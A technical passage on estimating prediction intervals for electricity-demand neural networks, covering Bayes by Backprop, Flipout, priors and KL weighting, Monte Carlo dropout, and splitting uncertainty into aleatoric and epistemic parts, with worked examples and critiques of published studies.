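The one-weight network shows what this buys. Its outcomes average 10 with a noise standard deviation of 5, and setting the gradients of $\mathcal{F}$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{n}{25} + \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

With a weak prior ($s = 10$), the learned spread is 0.50 after 100 cases and 0.05 after 10,000, which matches the exact Bayesian answer. A fixed drop rate gave a spread of 3 at both sample sizes. The match is exact only because this network has a single weight and its true posterior is a bell curve.

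### Noise from a shared weight draw

Bayes by Backprop draws the weights once per mini-batch, so a graphics processor can multiply the whole batch by one weight matrix. Drawing separate weights for each of 32 windows would take 396,032 random numbers per step in the small demand network. But a single draw gives every window in the batch the same sampling error.

In the one-weight network, the gradient for $\mu$ from case $n$ is $(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y_n)/25$. Near the optimum, the variance of its average over a batch of $N$ cases is

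$$\frac{1}{625}\left(\frac{25}{N} + \sigma^2\right) \text{ with one shared draw}, \qquad \frac{1}{625}\cdot\frac{25 + \sigma^2}{N} \text{ with separate draws.}$$

A larger batch averages out the noise in the data but not the variance $\sigma^2$ from the shared draw. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the two sources contribute equal variance at a batch size of 100. At a batch size of 1,000, the total variance is eleven times as large with a shared draw as with separate draws.

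This noise slows training and can make it fail. Valdenegro-Toro warns that Bayes by Backprop needs several times more passes through the data than ordinary training, and that the loss can grow without limit in large models.

### Flipout step by step

Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found a cheap way to give each window in the batch its own perturbation. Let $\overline{W}$ be the matrix of mean weights, with a row for each output of the layer and a column for each input. Flipout then takes three steps:

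1. Draw one base perturbation $\widehat{\Delta W}$ for the whole batch, with entries $\sigma\varepsilon$.
2. For each window $n$, draw two vectors of random signs, each entry being $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The vector $s_n$ has one sign per input, and $r_n$ has one per output.
3. Compute the layer's output for window $n$, where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $\phi$ is the layer's nonlinear function:

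$$y_n = \phi\Big(\overline{W}x_n + r_n \circ \big(\widehat{\Delta W}\,(s_n \circ x_n)\big)\Big).$$

This gives the same output as a network in which window $n$ has its own perturbation,

$$\Delta W_n = \widehat{\Delta W} \circ r_n s_n^{\top},$$

but the computer never has to build that matrix. Take a unit with inputs 1 and 2, mean weights 1 and 2, and base perturbations 0.1 and −0.3. Without noise, its inputs add up to 5. Suppose a window draws the input signs $+1$ and $-1$ and the output sign $-1$. Its weights are then 0.9 and 1.7, which give 4.3. The formula flips the second input to −2, multiplies by the base perturbations to get 0.7, flips that to −0.7 and adds it to 5, which is also 4.3.

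For the first layer of the demand network and a batch of 32, sampling a separate weight perturbation for each example would take 344,064 normal random numbers. Flipout needs 10,752, plus 7,424 random signs.

Flipout requires the perturbations of different weights to be independent, and each to have a distribution symmetric around zero. Flipping the sign of such a perturbation gives an equally likely value, so every window's weights still follow the intended distribution. If two weights tended to rise together, flipping one perturbation would make them move in opposite directions, which would change the distribution. Independent Gaussian weights meet both conditions. So does DropConnect, a relative of dropout that deletes individual weights, but only at a drop rate of 50%. At 10%, the perturbation is not symmetric, because it is usually small in one direction and occasionally large in the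 other.

With Flipout, each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, so a training step takes about twice as long unless the hardware does both at once.

### The measured gain, and what stays the same

Wen and colleagues split the gradient's variance into three parts. The first, $\alpha$, is the variance from a single example. The second, $\beta$, is the covariance between examples that comes from sharing signs, and $\gamma$ is the covariance that comes from sharing the base perturbation. For a batch of $N$ examples, the variance is:

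| Weight draws | Gradient variance |
|---|---|
| Separate for each example | $\alpha/N$ |
| One for the batch | $\alpha/N + \frac{N-1}{N}(\beta + \gamma)$ |
| Flipout | $\alpha/N + \frac{N-1}{N}\gamma$ |

Flipout cannot remove $\gamma$. In the one-weight network, it leaves this noise in place because the gradient for $\sigma$ contains $\varepsilon^2$, which doesn't depend on the sign of $\varepsilon$. In a wide layer, most of the noise in one weight's gradient comes from the perturbations of other weights, whose signs do differ between windows.

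The researchers measured the variance on partly trained image and language networks, with batch sizes $N$ from 1 to about 8,000. With one draw shared across the batch, the variance stopped falling between 100 and 1,000 examples. With Flipout, it kept falling in proportion to $1/N$ over the whole range. When they trained two image networks with batches of 8,192, Flipout needed about a third as many steps as a shared draw, which made training about 1.5 times faster after allowing for the doubled computation per step.

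Flipout should help much less at batch sizes where sharing one weight sample across the batch adds little noise to the gradient. On a language task with batches of 32, an LSTM with fixed Gaussian weight noise scored 1.227 bits per character with Flipout and 1.230 with shared noise (lower is better).

Flipout and Bayes by Backprop use the same set of weight distributions and have the same average gradient, objective and minimum. If a forecaster has better intervals when trained with Flipout, the difference comes from training. One run may have stopped before it converged, or the noise may have led the two runs to different solutions. In the large-batch experiments, the two methods generalised equally well.

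### The prior and the weight on the KL term

Many implementations give every weight a prior standard deviation of 1. According to Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, this choice implies a spread of about 1,000 in the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, when the data have a standard deviation of about 1. They instead divide the prior variance by the number of inputs to the layer. In the demand network, dividing a variance of 1 this way gives prior standard deviations of 0.077 for the first layer and 0.125 for the second. A prior can also be too narrow. As with dropout, $s = 1$ pulls the one-weight network's forecast down to 8 after 100 cases.

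Blundell and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero as the prior over the weights. The narrow Gaussian suits the many weights near zero, and the wide one allows a few large weights. The KL term has no closed form with this prior, so they estimated it from the same weight sample as the data loss.

Researchers disagree about whether to learn the prior's settings during training. Blundell and colleagues found that learning them made results worse. The prior has few settings and adapts quickly, so it fits the poor weights at the start of training and then holds the network near them. Graves recalculated the prior's mean and variance after every update. On a speech task, the network that also learned its weight spreads made the fewest errors of the ten variants he tried. Fixing the prior and comparing a few widths on later validation data avoids the problem Blundell and colleagues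 describe.

The weight on the KL term matters at least as much as the prior. $\mathcal{F}$ contains the KL term once and the loss for every training window, but most software averages the loss over a batch, so the KL term must be divided by the number of training windows, which is 8,760 for a year of hourly data. Graves divides by the number of batches, which is correct when the loss is summed over the batch. Using his divisor with an averaged loss makes the KL term too large by a factor of the batch size.

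Multiplying the KL term by $c$ has the same effect on the one-weight network as dividing the number of cases by $c$. With 100 cases and a KL term 32 times too large, the spread is 2.7 instead of 0.5. Wen and colleagues divided the KL term by ten in their large-batch experiments to improve accuracy. That is reasonable for a test of training speed, but in the one-weight network it would cut the spread to 0.16, as if every case had occurred ten times.

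Practitioners often anneal the KL term, raising its weight from zero to its full value over the first passes through the data so that the means can settle first. If training ends before the full weight has taken effect, the spreads will be too small. Blundell and colleagues instead kept the term's total the same in every pass but divided it unevenly among the batches, with about half on the first, a quarter on the second, and so on.

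### Starting spreads and the choice of layers

Graves started every weight's standard deviation at 0.075 and drew the means from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the demand network's first layer, with 168 standardised inputs, that would give each hidden unit a typical signal of 1.3 and typical noise of 1.0. Starting the weights' standard deviations at 1 would raise the noise to 13 and hide the signal.

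Very small starting spreads train smoothly but can stay small. When $\sigma$ is small, the KL term raises $\rho$ at each step by roughly the learning rate divided by the number of training windows. With a year of hourly data and a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent would need almost 900,000 steps to make a spread 2.7 times larger. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, is much faster, but it's still worth training from two different starting spreads. If the final intervals differ, the learned spread reflects the starting value as well as the data.

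Making every layer variational takes more computation and makes training less stable. Valdenegro-Toro reports that more variational layers give better uncertainty estimates but slow the model, and that the loss of a large network can still explode with Flipout. *Forecasting VIX using Bayesian Deep Learning* (Hortúa and Mora, 2024) forecasts a stock-market volatility index with three kinds of deep network and makes only the last layer of each one variational. In the small demand network, the last layer holds 1,560 of the 12,376 parameters. Making only that layer variational leaves out any uncertainty about what the earlier layers learned, including how they respond to temperatures that were not in the training data.

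### Training with the prior switched off

Some published comparisons train Flipout layers without the KL term, which disables the prior. The objective is then the average loss over weights drawn from $q$. This average cannot be lower than the loss at the single best setting of the weights, so the best $q$ puts all its probability on that setting and has no spread.

The gradients show the same thing. Graves's formulas for the variance of one weight are

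$$\frac{\partial\,\text{data loss}}{\partial \sigma^2} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g^2\big] \ge 0, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient for the weight. The data loss can only push the variance down. The $-1/\sigma^2$ in the KL term is what pushes it back up, and it grows stronger as the spread gets smaller.

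Without the KL term, the spread collapses gradually, so the problem is easy to miss. Suppose the one-weight network has 100 cases, starts at the correct spread of 0.5, and is trained without that term by plain gradient descent on the summed loss, with a learning rate of 0.01. The spread falls to about 0.12 after 1,000 steps, 0.04 after 10,000 and 0.01 after 100,000. A forecaster trained this way still produces an interval with an epistemic part, but its width depends on the starting spread and on when training stopped, so results from such a network are weak evidence about variational layers.

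### Recurrent forecasters

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every hour, so a small perturbation compounds. For example, if a memory multiplies its value by 0.98 each hour, 3.4% of the original value remains after a week. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, a draw one standard deviation higher leaves 18.5%, and one standard deviation lower leaves 0.6%. This variation makes the gradients very noisy. Graves trained a recurrent speech network with one weight draw per sequence and reported longer training and noisier error curves.

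In ordinary layers, the local reparameterisation trick avoids drawing weights by adding the noise to each unit's output, and its gradients are even less noisy than Flipout's. Wen and colleagues point out that it doesn't give correct gradients when a network reuses its weights, as a recurrent network does at every hour. Flipout works in these networks if each window keeps the same signs for the whole sequence, for the same reason that Monte Carlo dropout keeps one mask. A layer that draws new signs at every call doesn't meet this condition.

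Coscia, Welling and colleagues (2025), in *BARNN*, let the weights change over time on purpose. At time step $t$, a small extra network reads the past values and outputs one positive coefficient $\alpha_t$ for each layer. The layer's weights are

$$\omega_t = \alpha_t\,\Omega\,(1 + \varepsilon),$$

where $\Omega$ holds ordinary fixed weights and $\varepsilon$ is new standard normal noise for each one. The prior is the average of these weight distributions over the training sequences, approximated by a bell curve, so nobody has to choose its width. For a layer with $|\Omega|$ weights, the KL term is

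$$\frac{|\Omega|}{2}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha_t - \beta_t}{\gamma_t}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\alpha_t}{\gamma_t}\right)^2 - 1 - 2\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{\gamma_t}\right],$$

where $\beta_t$ is the mean of the coefficient over the sequences and $\gamma_t$ its root mean square. Since $\Omega$ has dropped out, this term affects only the coefficients.

Coscia and colleagues tested BARNN on synthetic series made from five sine waves. BARNN's mean squared error was 0.043, compared with 0.048 for Monte Carlo dropout at a 20% drop rate and 0.081 for the plain network. Its NLL was −0.166, compared with −0.075 for dropout. In simulations of three physical equations over 320 steps, BARNN had better average NLL and calibration than dropout on all three, though the results varied widely between training runs. Dropout matched BARNN's error on one equation and had lower error on the other two. About 30 draws were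 enough for stable results.

The formula has a drawback for epistemic uncertainty because it sets each weight's standard deviation equal to the size of its mean. In the one-weight network, if the coefficient is the same for every case, the KL term is zero and the best fit has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, whether there are 100 cases or 10,000. A wide layer averages much of this noise away, but more data does not directly reduce it, which is Osband's objection to a fixed drop rate. BARNN also draws new noise at every step, so a path through tomorrow's 24 hours does not come from one plausible network.

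### One network for all cases

Flipout has a related problem when a forecast covers several cases at once, because each row of a batch gets its own random signs and therefore its own sampled weights. Each row's interval is still correct, but the interval for a sum or maximum across rows is not.

Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand in twelve regions, one per row, and the epistemic standard deviation is 0.2 GW in each. If the errors come from the same uncertain weights and move together, the standard deviation of the total is 2.4 GW. Flipout makes the twelve errors nearly independent, so they partly cancel and the total appears to have a standard deviation of only 0.7 GW. The same problem affects the daily peak if each hour has its own row.

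Flipout and Bayes by Backprop learn the same parameters, so the operator can train with Flipout, then turn off its random sign flips for forecasting and draw one set of weights per pass for all rows.

Even for a single case, copying the window many times within one Flipout batch is risky in a narrow layer, because all the copies share the sizes of the base perturbation. In the one-weight network, every copy would be the same distance above or below 10, so a small base draw would make the spread look small too. Repeated calls avoid this because each uses a new base draw.

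### Gaps between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues proved that independent weights limit the uncertainty a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can express between data points, and better training can't remove this limit. Suppose two points lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a straight line through it. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the forecast's epistemic variance cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.3 GW at both ends, it is at most 0.42 GW in the middle, however little the network has learned about conditions there. This situation is common because standardised inputs put the middle of the data near the origin.

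Part of the proof is short. If the first layer's weights are fixed, the variance of the forecast $f(x)$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \operatorname{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ its output weight and $b$ the output bias. Each squared term is flat and then curves upwards, so the sum can't have a hump in the middle. A network with only its last layer variational, like those of Hortúa and Mora, has this form if that layer is linear, draws its weights independently and follows a single layer of ReLU units. The same argument covers Monte Carlo dropout when it doesn't drop inputs.

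A hump in uncertainty requires weights that compensate for each other. Suppose one ReLU unit switches on at $x = -0.5$ and another at $x = 0.5$, both with slope 1, and there are data at $x = 1$. Raising the first unit's output weight by 0.2 and lowering the second's by 0.6 raises the forecast by 0.1 at $x = 0$ but leaves it unchanged at $x = 1$. A distribution that correlates the two weights can therefore be uncertain at 0 and confident at 1. If the weights vary independently, uncertainty in the first produces three times as much spread at $x = 1$ as at $x = 0$.

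The theorem does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that such networks can produce almost any pattern of means and variances with independent Gaussian weights, but ELBO training did not find the right one. Between two clusters of data, the trained networks' standard deviations were often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from a solution whose standard deviation rose correctly between the clusters, further training removed the rise, so the objective is at least part of the cause.

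Farquhar, Smith and Gal were more optimistic in 2020, arguing that assuming independent weights becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. They judged the approximation by image classification and by closeness to the posterior over weights, whereas Foong and colleagues compared the uncertainty of the forecasts, which prediction intervals depend on.

Random test sets can hide this weakness. In an earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) compared them with test sets made from the middle third of the data along one input. Networks with independent Gaussian weights were among the best on the random sets, but on the middle thirds of two datasets their log-likelihood was very low, about as bad as that of an ordinary network. An older method, the linearised Laplace approximation, avoided these failures. It fits a single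 Gaussian around the trained weights, including their correlations, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

In the later study, the researchers started with five records from one of those two datasets, on ship propulsion, and repeatedly added the record with the highest predicted variance, 50 times in all. A variational network with one hidden layer had an error of 0.94 with this method, compared with 0.15 when they added records at random. Always predicting the average would have given an error of about 1. Selecting by variance kept adding records at the edges of the data and none from the clusters nearest the centre.

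## Computing the interval and its two parts

The spread between weight draws gives only the epistemic part of a prediction interval. The most direct way to get the other part, the noise, is to have the network forecast it too. The same calculation then works for both dropout and variational layers, because it requires only a list of weight draws.

### A second output for the noise

For each future hour, a two-head network outputs the mean $\hat y$ and the logarithm of the noise variance, $s = \log \hat\sigma^2$. In the small demand network, the second head adds 1,560 parameters to the original 12,376. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed this kind of network in 1994. Kendall and Gal (2017) combined the idea with Monte Carlo dropout in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*

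The training data contain no labels for the noise. The network learns it from the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for one outcome $y$ is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-s}(y-\hat y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s.$$

A larger predicted variance shrinks the first term and raises the second. Over many similar evenings, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, so errors of about 1.2 GW lead the network to predict a variance of about 1.44 GW². Kendall and Gal predict the logarithm of the variance because it can take any value and keeps the loss from dividing by zero.

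Variational layers still need the KL term during training. Dropout still needs weight decay, but it no longer needs the noise-precision formula, because each forecast now has its own variance. With $N$ training windows, the weight-decay coefficient becomes $p\,l^2/(2N)$, or about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for a year of hourly windows with $p = 0.9$ and $l = 1$.

### From weight draws to one interval

With the network trained, the interval takes five steps:

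1. Run the network $T$ times on the same input window with a new weight draw each time, and record the mean $\hat y_t$ and variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$ from each pass.
2. Average the means to get the point forecast.
3. Average the variances to get the aleatoric part.
4. Take the variance of the means to get the epistemic part.
5. Add the two parts, take the square root, and go 1.96 times that distance either side of the forecast.

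The reason for adding the parts is a short piece of algebra. If the weights were known to be $w$, the outcome would have mean $\mu_w$ and variance $\sigma_w^2$, so the average of $y^2$ would be $\sigma_w^2 + \mu_w^2$. Averaging over the weight distribution $q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[y^2] = \mathbb{E}_q[\sigma_w^2] + \mathbb{E}_q[\mu_w^2], \qquad \mathbb{E}[y] = \mathbb{E}_q[\mu_w].$$

The variance of $y$ is the first quantity minus the square of the second:

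$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\sigma_w^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\mu_w^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_q[\mu_w]\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. Replacing each expectation with an average over the draws gives the formula that Kendall and Gal use:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\sigma_t^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2.$$

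The formula was written for dropout, but the algebra doesn't depend on how the weights vary. It is exact for whatever $q$ the user supplies, so if a dropout distribution is too wide or a variational one is too narrow, that error carries over to the second part.

Suppose five draws give these forecasts:

| Draw | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 24 |
| 2 | 102 | 27 |
| 3 | 101 | 25 |
| 4 | 97 | 23 |
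| 5 | 102 | 26 |

The point forecast is 100 and the aleatoric part is 25. The means differ from 100 by −2, 2, 1, −3 and 2, and the average of the squared differences, 4.4, is the epistemic part. The total variance is 29.4, its square root is 5.42, and the 95% interval runs from about 89.4 to 110.6.

With so few draws, dividing the sum of squares by $T$ underestimates the variance of the means, and dividing by $T - 1$ would give 5.5 instead of 4.4. With a hundred draws, the two estimates differ by only 1%.

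Energy forecasters adopted this design early. Serpell, Araya and colleagues (2020) started with a network that outputs a mean and a variance, which ignores the uncertainty from limited data. They added Monte Carlo dropout and tested the resulting intervals on seven energy series. More recently, in *Gated recurrent unit model for forecasting greenhouse gas concentrations with uncertainty quantification*, Kimei, Nyambo and colleagues (2026) forecast hourly methane, carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide one hour ahead on a dairy farm in Tanzania. Their recurrent network has two heads. They added the variances from 100 dropout passes and found that the total settled after about 80. Their 95% intervals contained 93.6% to 94.8% of later readings.

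### A band made from the means alone

The most common mistake is to leave out the second head and build the interval from the spread of the means alone. In the five-draw example, this gives $100 \pm 1.96\sqrt{4.4}$, or 95.9 to 104.1, which contains only about 55% of outcomes if the full variance of 29.4 is right. Leaving out the epistemic part instead would lower coverage only from 95% to 93%.

The narrow band estimates only where the *average* outcome for these inputs lies. An operator could use it to judge whether the record holds enough similar evenings, but not to set a reserve.

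Published forecasts still contain this mistake. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (Hong and Baker, 2025) predicts weekly hospital cases of RSV, a respiratory virus, in 34 US states. Its "95% prediction intervals" are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of 50 dropout passes, with no noise added. The paper describes the calibration as reasonable, but all its evaluation metrics measure the accuracy of the point forecast.

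In *Integrated CNN–LSTM–XGBoost hybrid model predicts shale oil seismic attributes*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forecast oil prices with an interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean of 100 dropout passes. They report coverage of 93.9% and an average width of 4.52 dollars a barrel, but their typical forecast error is 3.61 dollars. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, which is roughly how the researchers describe them, a band of average width (±2.26 dollars) contains about 47% of outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with the reported 93.9% unless the band widened whenever the error was large.

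### Gaussian limits or quantiles of the mixture

The two-part formula gives the correct variance for the sampled forecasts whatever the shape of their distribution. Going 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean also treats the combined distribution as normal, although it is a mixture of $T$ normal distributions, one per weight draw.

The mixture's quantiles can be estimated by drawing many random outcomes from each pass, $\hat y_t + \hat\sigma_t\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ standard normal, and taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of all the outcomes together. This takes little compute because the network doesn't have to run again. For the five draws above, the mixture's 95% interval is 89.5 to 110.7, so the simpler formula is good enough here.

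The Gaussian formula and the mixture's quantiles give different intervals when the draws disagree strongly. If half the draws forecast 90 GW for a deep freeze and half forecast 100 GW, each with noise of 1.2 GW, the Gaussian interval runs from 84.9 to 105.1 GW and the mixture's from 88.0 to 102.0 GW. The Gaussian interval can also be too narrow. If all the draws agree on the mean but half give a noise variance of 1 and half give 9, it extends 4.4 either side of the mean, while the mixture's extends 4.9. The shortfall grows at the 99% level, which matters most for reserves. Since sampling takes little compute, the mixture's quantiles are the better default.

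Neither method helps if the noise is skewed, because each pass still assumes normal noise. In *Multi-step probabilistic forecasting model using deep learning parametrized distributions*, Serpell, Valle and Allende object that intervals from Monte Carlo dropout usually make this assumption, although real time series are often skewed. One simple remedy is to forecast the logarithm of the series and convert the ends of the interval back. An interval of ±0.2 on the log scale around a forecast of 100 becomes 82 to 122.

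### Noise measured on validation data

The noise can also come from the network's errors on data it did not train on. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, used this method to forecast the daily number of completed trips in eight North American cities. They measured the average squared error on $V$ validation cases,

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big(y'_v - f(x'_v)\big)^2,$$

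and added it to the variance of the dropout passes. The network needs no second head and no new loss, so the method works on a forecaster that someone has already trained.

Validation errors include the model's own mistakes as well as the noise. Zhu and Laptev show that, for an unbiased model, $\hat\sigma^2$ is on average the true noise variance plus the variance of the forecast across training sets. Adding the dropout variance then counts some of the epistemic uncertainty twice. They accept this because it makes the interval slightly too wide instead of too narrow, and because the excess disappears as the training set grows.

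Their model had two stages, an LSTM encoder that summarised the last 28 days and a prediction network that turned the summary into a forecast. They trained on three years of data, validated on four months and tested on the next eight. With a 5% drop rate, the 95% intervals had these average coverages:

| What the interval included | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Dropout in the prediction network only | 78.2% |
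| Dropout in the encoder as well | 90.6% |
| Dropout in both, plus the validation noise | 95.2% |

The average conceals some variation, since the coverage of the full interval ranged from 90.5% in Chicago to 99.2% in Boston.

If the errors were normal, 90.6% coverage implies that the dropout spread was about 85% as large as the typical error, compared with 39% in the five-draw example. This would explain why the band made from the means alone did better here than the earlier warning suggests. The validation noise was only a little over half the typical error, so dropout supplied most of the interval's width. The dropout spread depends on the drop rate, but Zhu and Laptev found it fairly stable over a range of rates and chose the one that did best on the validation data. The result supports the total width well, but it is only weak evidence that either part measures what its name suggests.

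A single noise level is also wrong for seasonal series. *Predicting regional influenza epidemics with uncertainty estimation using commuting data in Japan* (Murayama, Shimizu and colleagues, 2021) applied Zhu and Laptev's method to weekly influenza cases in 47 prefectures and found the intervals much too wide in summer, when there are few cases. The paper replaced the overall validation error with the errors from a five-week window at the same time of year. For forecasts one week ahead, the average interval narrowed by 30%, from 967 patients to 675, and coverage fell only from 91.1% to 90.8%. Five weeks ahead, the interval narrowed by 29% and coverage fell from 89.9% to 88.2%, so both methods fell short of 95% at both horizons.

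The seasonal version needs at least a full year of validation data, and each noise estimate uses only five weekly errors. It suits hourly demand better, because five weeks contain 35 readings of 7 pm demand. Even so, a second head is more flexible if it learns the right variance, because it can respond to temperature and holidays as well as the calendar.

### When training gives the wrong variance

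The second head learns from training errors, which overfitting makes too small. Suppose the true noise is 1.2 GW but the network's training errors are only 0.8 GW. A 95% interval built on 0.8 GW contains at most 81% of future outcomes. If the forecast passes exactly through a training point, the network can lower the loss without limit by shrinking the predicted variance there toward zero. Stopping training when the NLL on later validation data begins to rise limits this overfitting.

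Random weights instead increase the learned variance. Each training error includes the effect of that step's weight draw, so the variance learned by the second head includes the spread of the draws, and the two-part formula then adds that spread again. In the one-weight network with dropout, a single learned variance settles at 35, which is 25 for the noise, 9 for the dropout and 1 for the squared bias. Adding the dropout variance again gives a total of 44, although the squared error of the average forecast is only 26. The variational version has a weight variance of 0.25 after 100 cases, so its double counting is negligible. Double counting is therefore serious mainly when the sampled weights vary far more than they should.

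The most troublesome fault comes from the way NLL training weights its examples. The gradient for the mean is

$$\frac{\hat y - y}{\hat\sigma^2},$$

so an example with a large predicted variance has little influence on the mean. This is helpful if the example is truly noisy, and Kendall and Gal present it as an advantage because it makes training less sensitive to bad data. But the network may predict a large variance only because it hasn't yet learned to forecast such cases. They then count for less, the mean forecast for them improves slowly or not at all, and the variance stays large.

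Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error reached the best fit within 100,000 updates. After ten million updates, a network trained on the NLL still failed to fit part of the curve and predicted a wide noise band there. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that a point in the badly fitted region had come to count about a hundredth as much as it would under equal weighting.

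A demand forecaster could make the same mistake with deep freezes. The training data contains few of them, so the network fits them badly at first and may estimate a large aleatoric part when the real problem is a poor forecast. The operator would then wrongly conclude that better training could not help.

Seitzer and colleagues propose a modified loss, called $\beta$-NLL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta} = \big\lfloor \hat\sigma^{2\beta} \big\rfloor \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} \right).$$

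The brackets mean that backpropagation treats the factor as a constant, so it changes how much each example counts but not what the network should predict for it. The gradient for the mean becomes $(\hat y - y)/\hat\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary NLL training, and with $\beta = 1$ the mean is trained exactly as it would be with squared error. Suppose the predicted noise is 1 GW on ordinary evenings and 5 GW in a freeze. Under the NLL, an error in the freeze counts 1/25 as much as an error of the same size on an ordinary evening. It counts 1/5 as much with $\beta = 0.5$ and equally with $\beta = 1$.

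They recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$. On two tasks of predicting how an object moves when an agent acts on it, this setting cut the error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 and from 0.00163 to 0.00096, and improved the log-likelihood on both. On twelve standard regression datasets, the error fell on most but rose from 1.22 to 2.35 on the small yacht dataset. The log-likelihood got worse when they estimated depth from photographs. Training with plain squared error was as accurate as the best method on all twelve regression datasets, which favours Zhu and Laptev's approach when the point forecast matters most. Losses based on a distribution with heavier tails than the normal generally gave a better log-likelihood but less accurate means. None of these tests involved a series like electricity demand.

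The value of $\beta$-NLL does not measure forecast quality, so early stopping should use the ordinary NLL. The $\beta$-NLL factor also changes the balance between the data loss and the KL penalty on the weights. If the target is standardised and the predicted noise standard deviation is 0.1 everywhere, $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the data loss by 0.1, which has the same effect as making the KL term ten times too large. Dividing the factors by their mini-batch average restores the balance when the noise is constant, and roughly does so otherwise.

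### Several hours ahead

The small demand network forecasts all 24 hours at once. Each pass draws the weights once and outputs 24 means and 24 variances, and the two-part formula applies to each hour separately.

Other forecasters work recursively: they predict one hour, feed the result back as an input, and predict the next. The uncertainty then has to travel along the whole path. For each path:

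1. Draw one set of weights and keep it for every hour.
2. Forecast the mean and variance for the next hour.
3. Draw a random outcome from that bell curve and feed it back as if it had happened.
4. Repeat to the end of the horizon.

The interval for each hour comes from the percentiles of many such paths. An interval for a daily total or peak is just as easy to get, by computing the total or peak on each path first. The 24-hour network cannot produce these daily intervals reliably because it predicts a variance for each hour but not whether noise at 7 pm carries over to 8 pm. Treating the hours as independent makes the total look too certain.

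A simple example shows why the details matter. Suppose the forecaster predicts the change in demand from one hour to the next. Its weights leave that change uncertain by 0.1 GW, always in the same direction for a given draw, and each hour adds independent noise of 0.3 GW. At hour 24, the methods give:

| Method | Standard deviation | Actual coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One weight draw per path, random outcomes fed back | 2.8 GW | 95% |
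| New weights every hour, random outcomes fed back | 1.5 GW | 72% |
| One weight draw per path, means fed back | 2.4 GW | 91% |

With new weights every hour, errors that should accumulate partly cancel. Feeding back the mean throws away the noise from the first 23 hours.

Splitting the forecast variance into its two parts requires several paths for each weight draw, such as 20 paths for each of 50 draws. The aleatoric part is the average variance among paths that share a draw. The epistemic part is the variance of the 50 draw averages minus one twentieth of the aleatoric part, because averaging 20 paths leaves that much aleatoric variance in each average.

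Hong and Baker forecast RSV up to 100 weeks ahead, with new dropout masks for each week. Their network takes estimated past cases from a separate model without dropout, rather than from its own forecasts, so the band leaves out uncertainty about those cases. Independent masks can still give a usable epistemic spread for a single week, but not for a season's total.

Their test also used the observed weather, which isn't available when the forecast is made. Hong and Baker suggest using several weather scenarios to account for uncertainty in the weather. In the recursive procedure, each path would use a different member of a weather centre's ensemble, a set of equally plausible forecasts, so that uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature also widens the demand interval.

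## Checking whether the two parts measure what they claim

Nobody observes the true aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty of tomorrow's demand, so we cannot check the two estimates directly. We can instead change something that should affect the two parts in a known way and see whether the estimates change as expected.

| Change | Aleatoric part should | Epistemic part should |
|---|---|---|
| More training records, same inputs | Stay the same | Fall |
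| An informative new input | Fall | Rise or fall |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Match the noise there | Rise |
| Noisier outcomes | Rise | Rise slightly |

A sound split must change each part when that part should change and hold it steady when only the other should. The first condition is not enough, because de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the total variance also falls with more training records and rises with noisier outcomes. A forecaster who reported the total as both parts would therefore see both numbers move in the right direction.

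De Jong and colleagues expect added noise to leave the epistemic part unchanged except in extreme cases. For squared error this is only approximately true, because the average of noisier records is less certain. With four similar January evenings and a noise standard deviation of 1.2 GW, the epistemic variance is 0.36 GW², and doubling that standard deviation raises it to 1.44 GW². With a hundred evenings it rises only from 0.014 to 0.058 GW², which is small compared with the noise variance.

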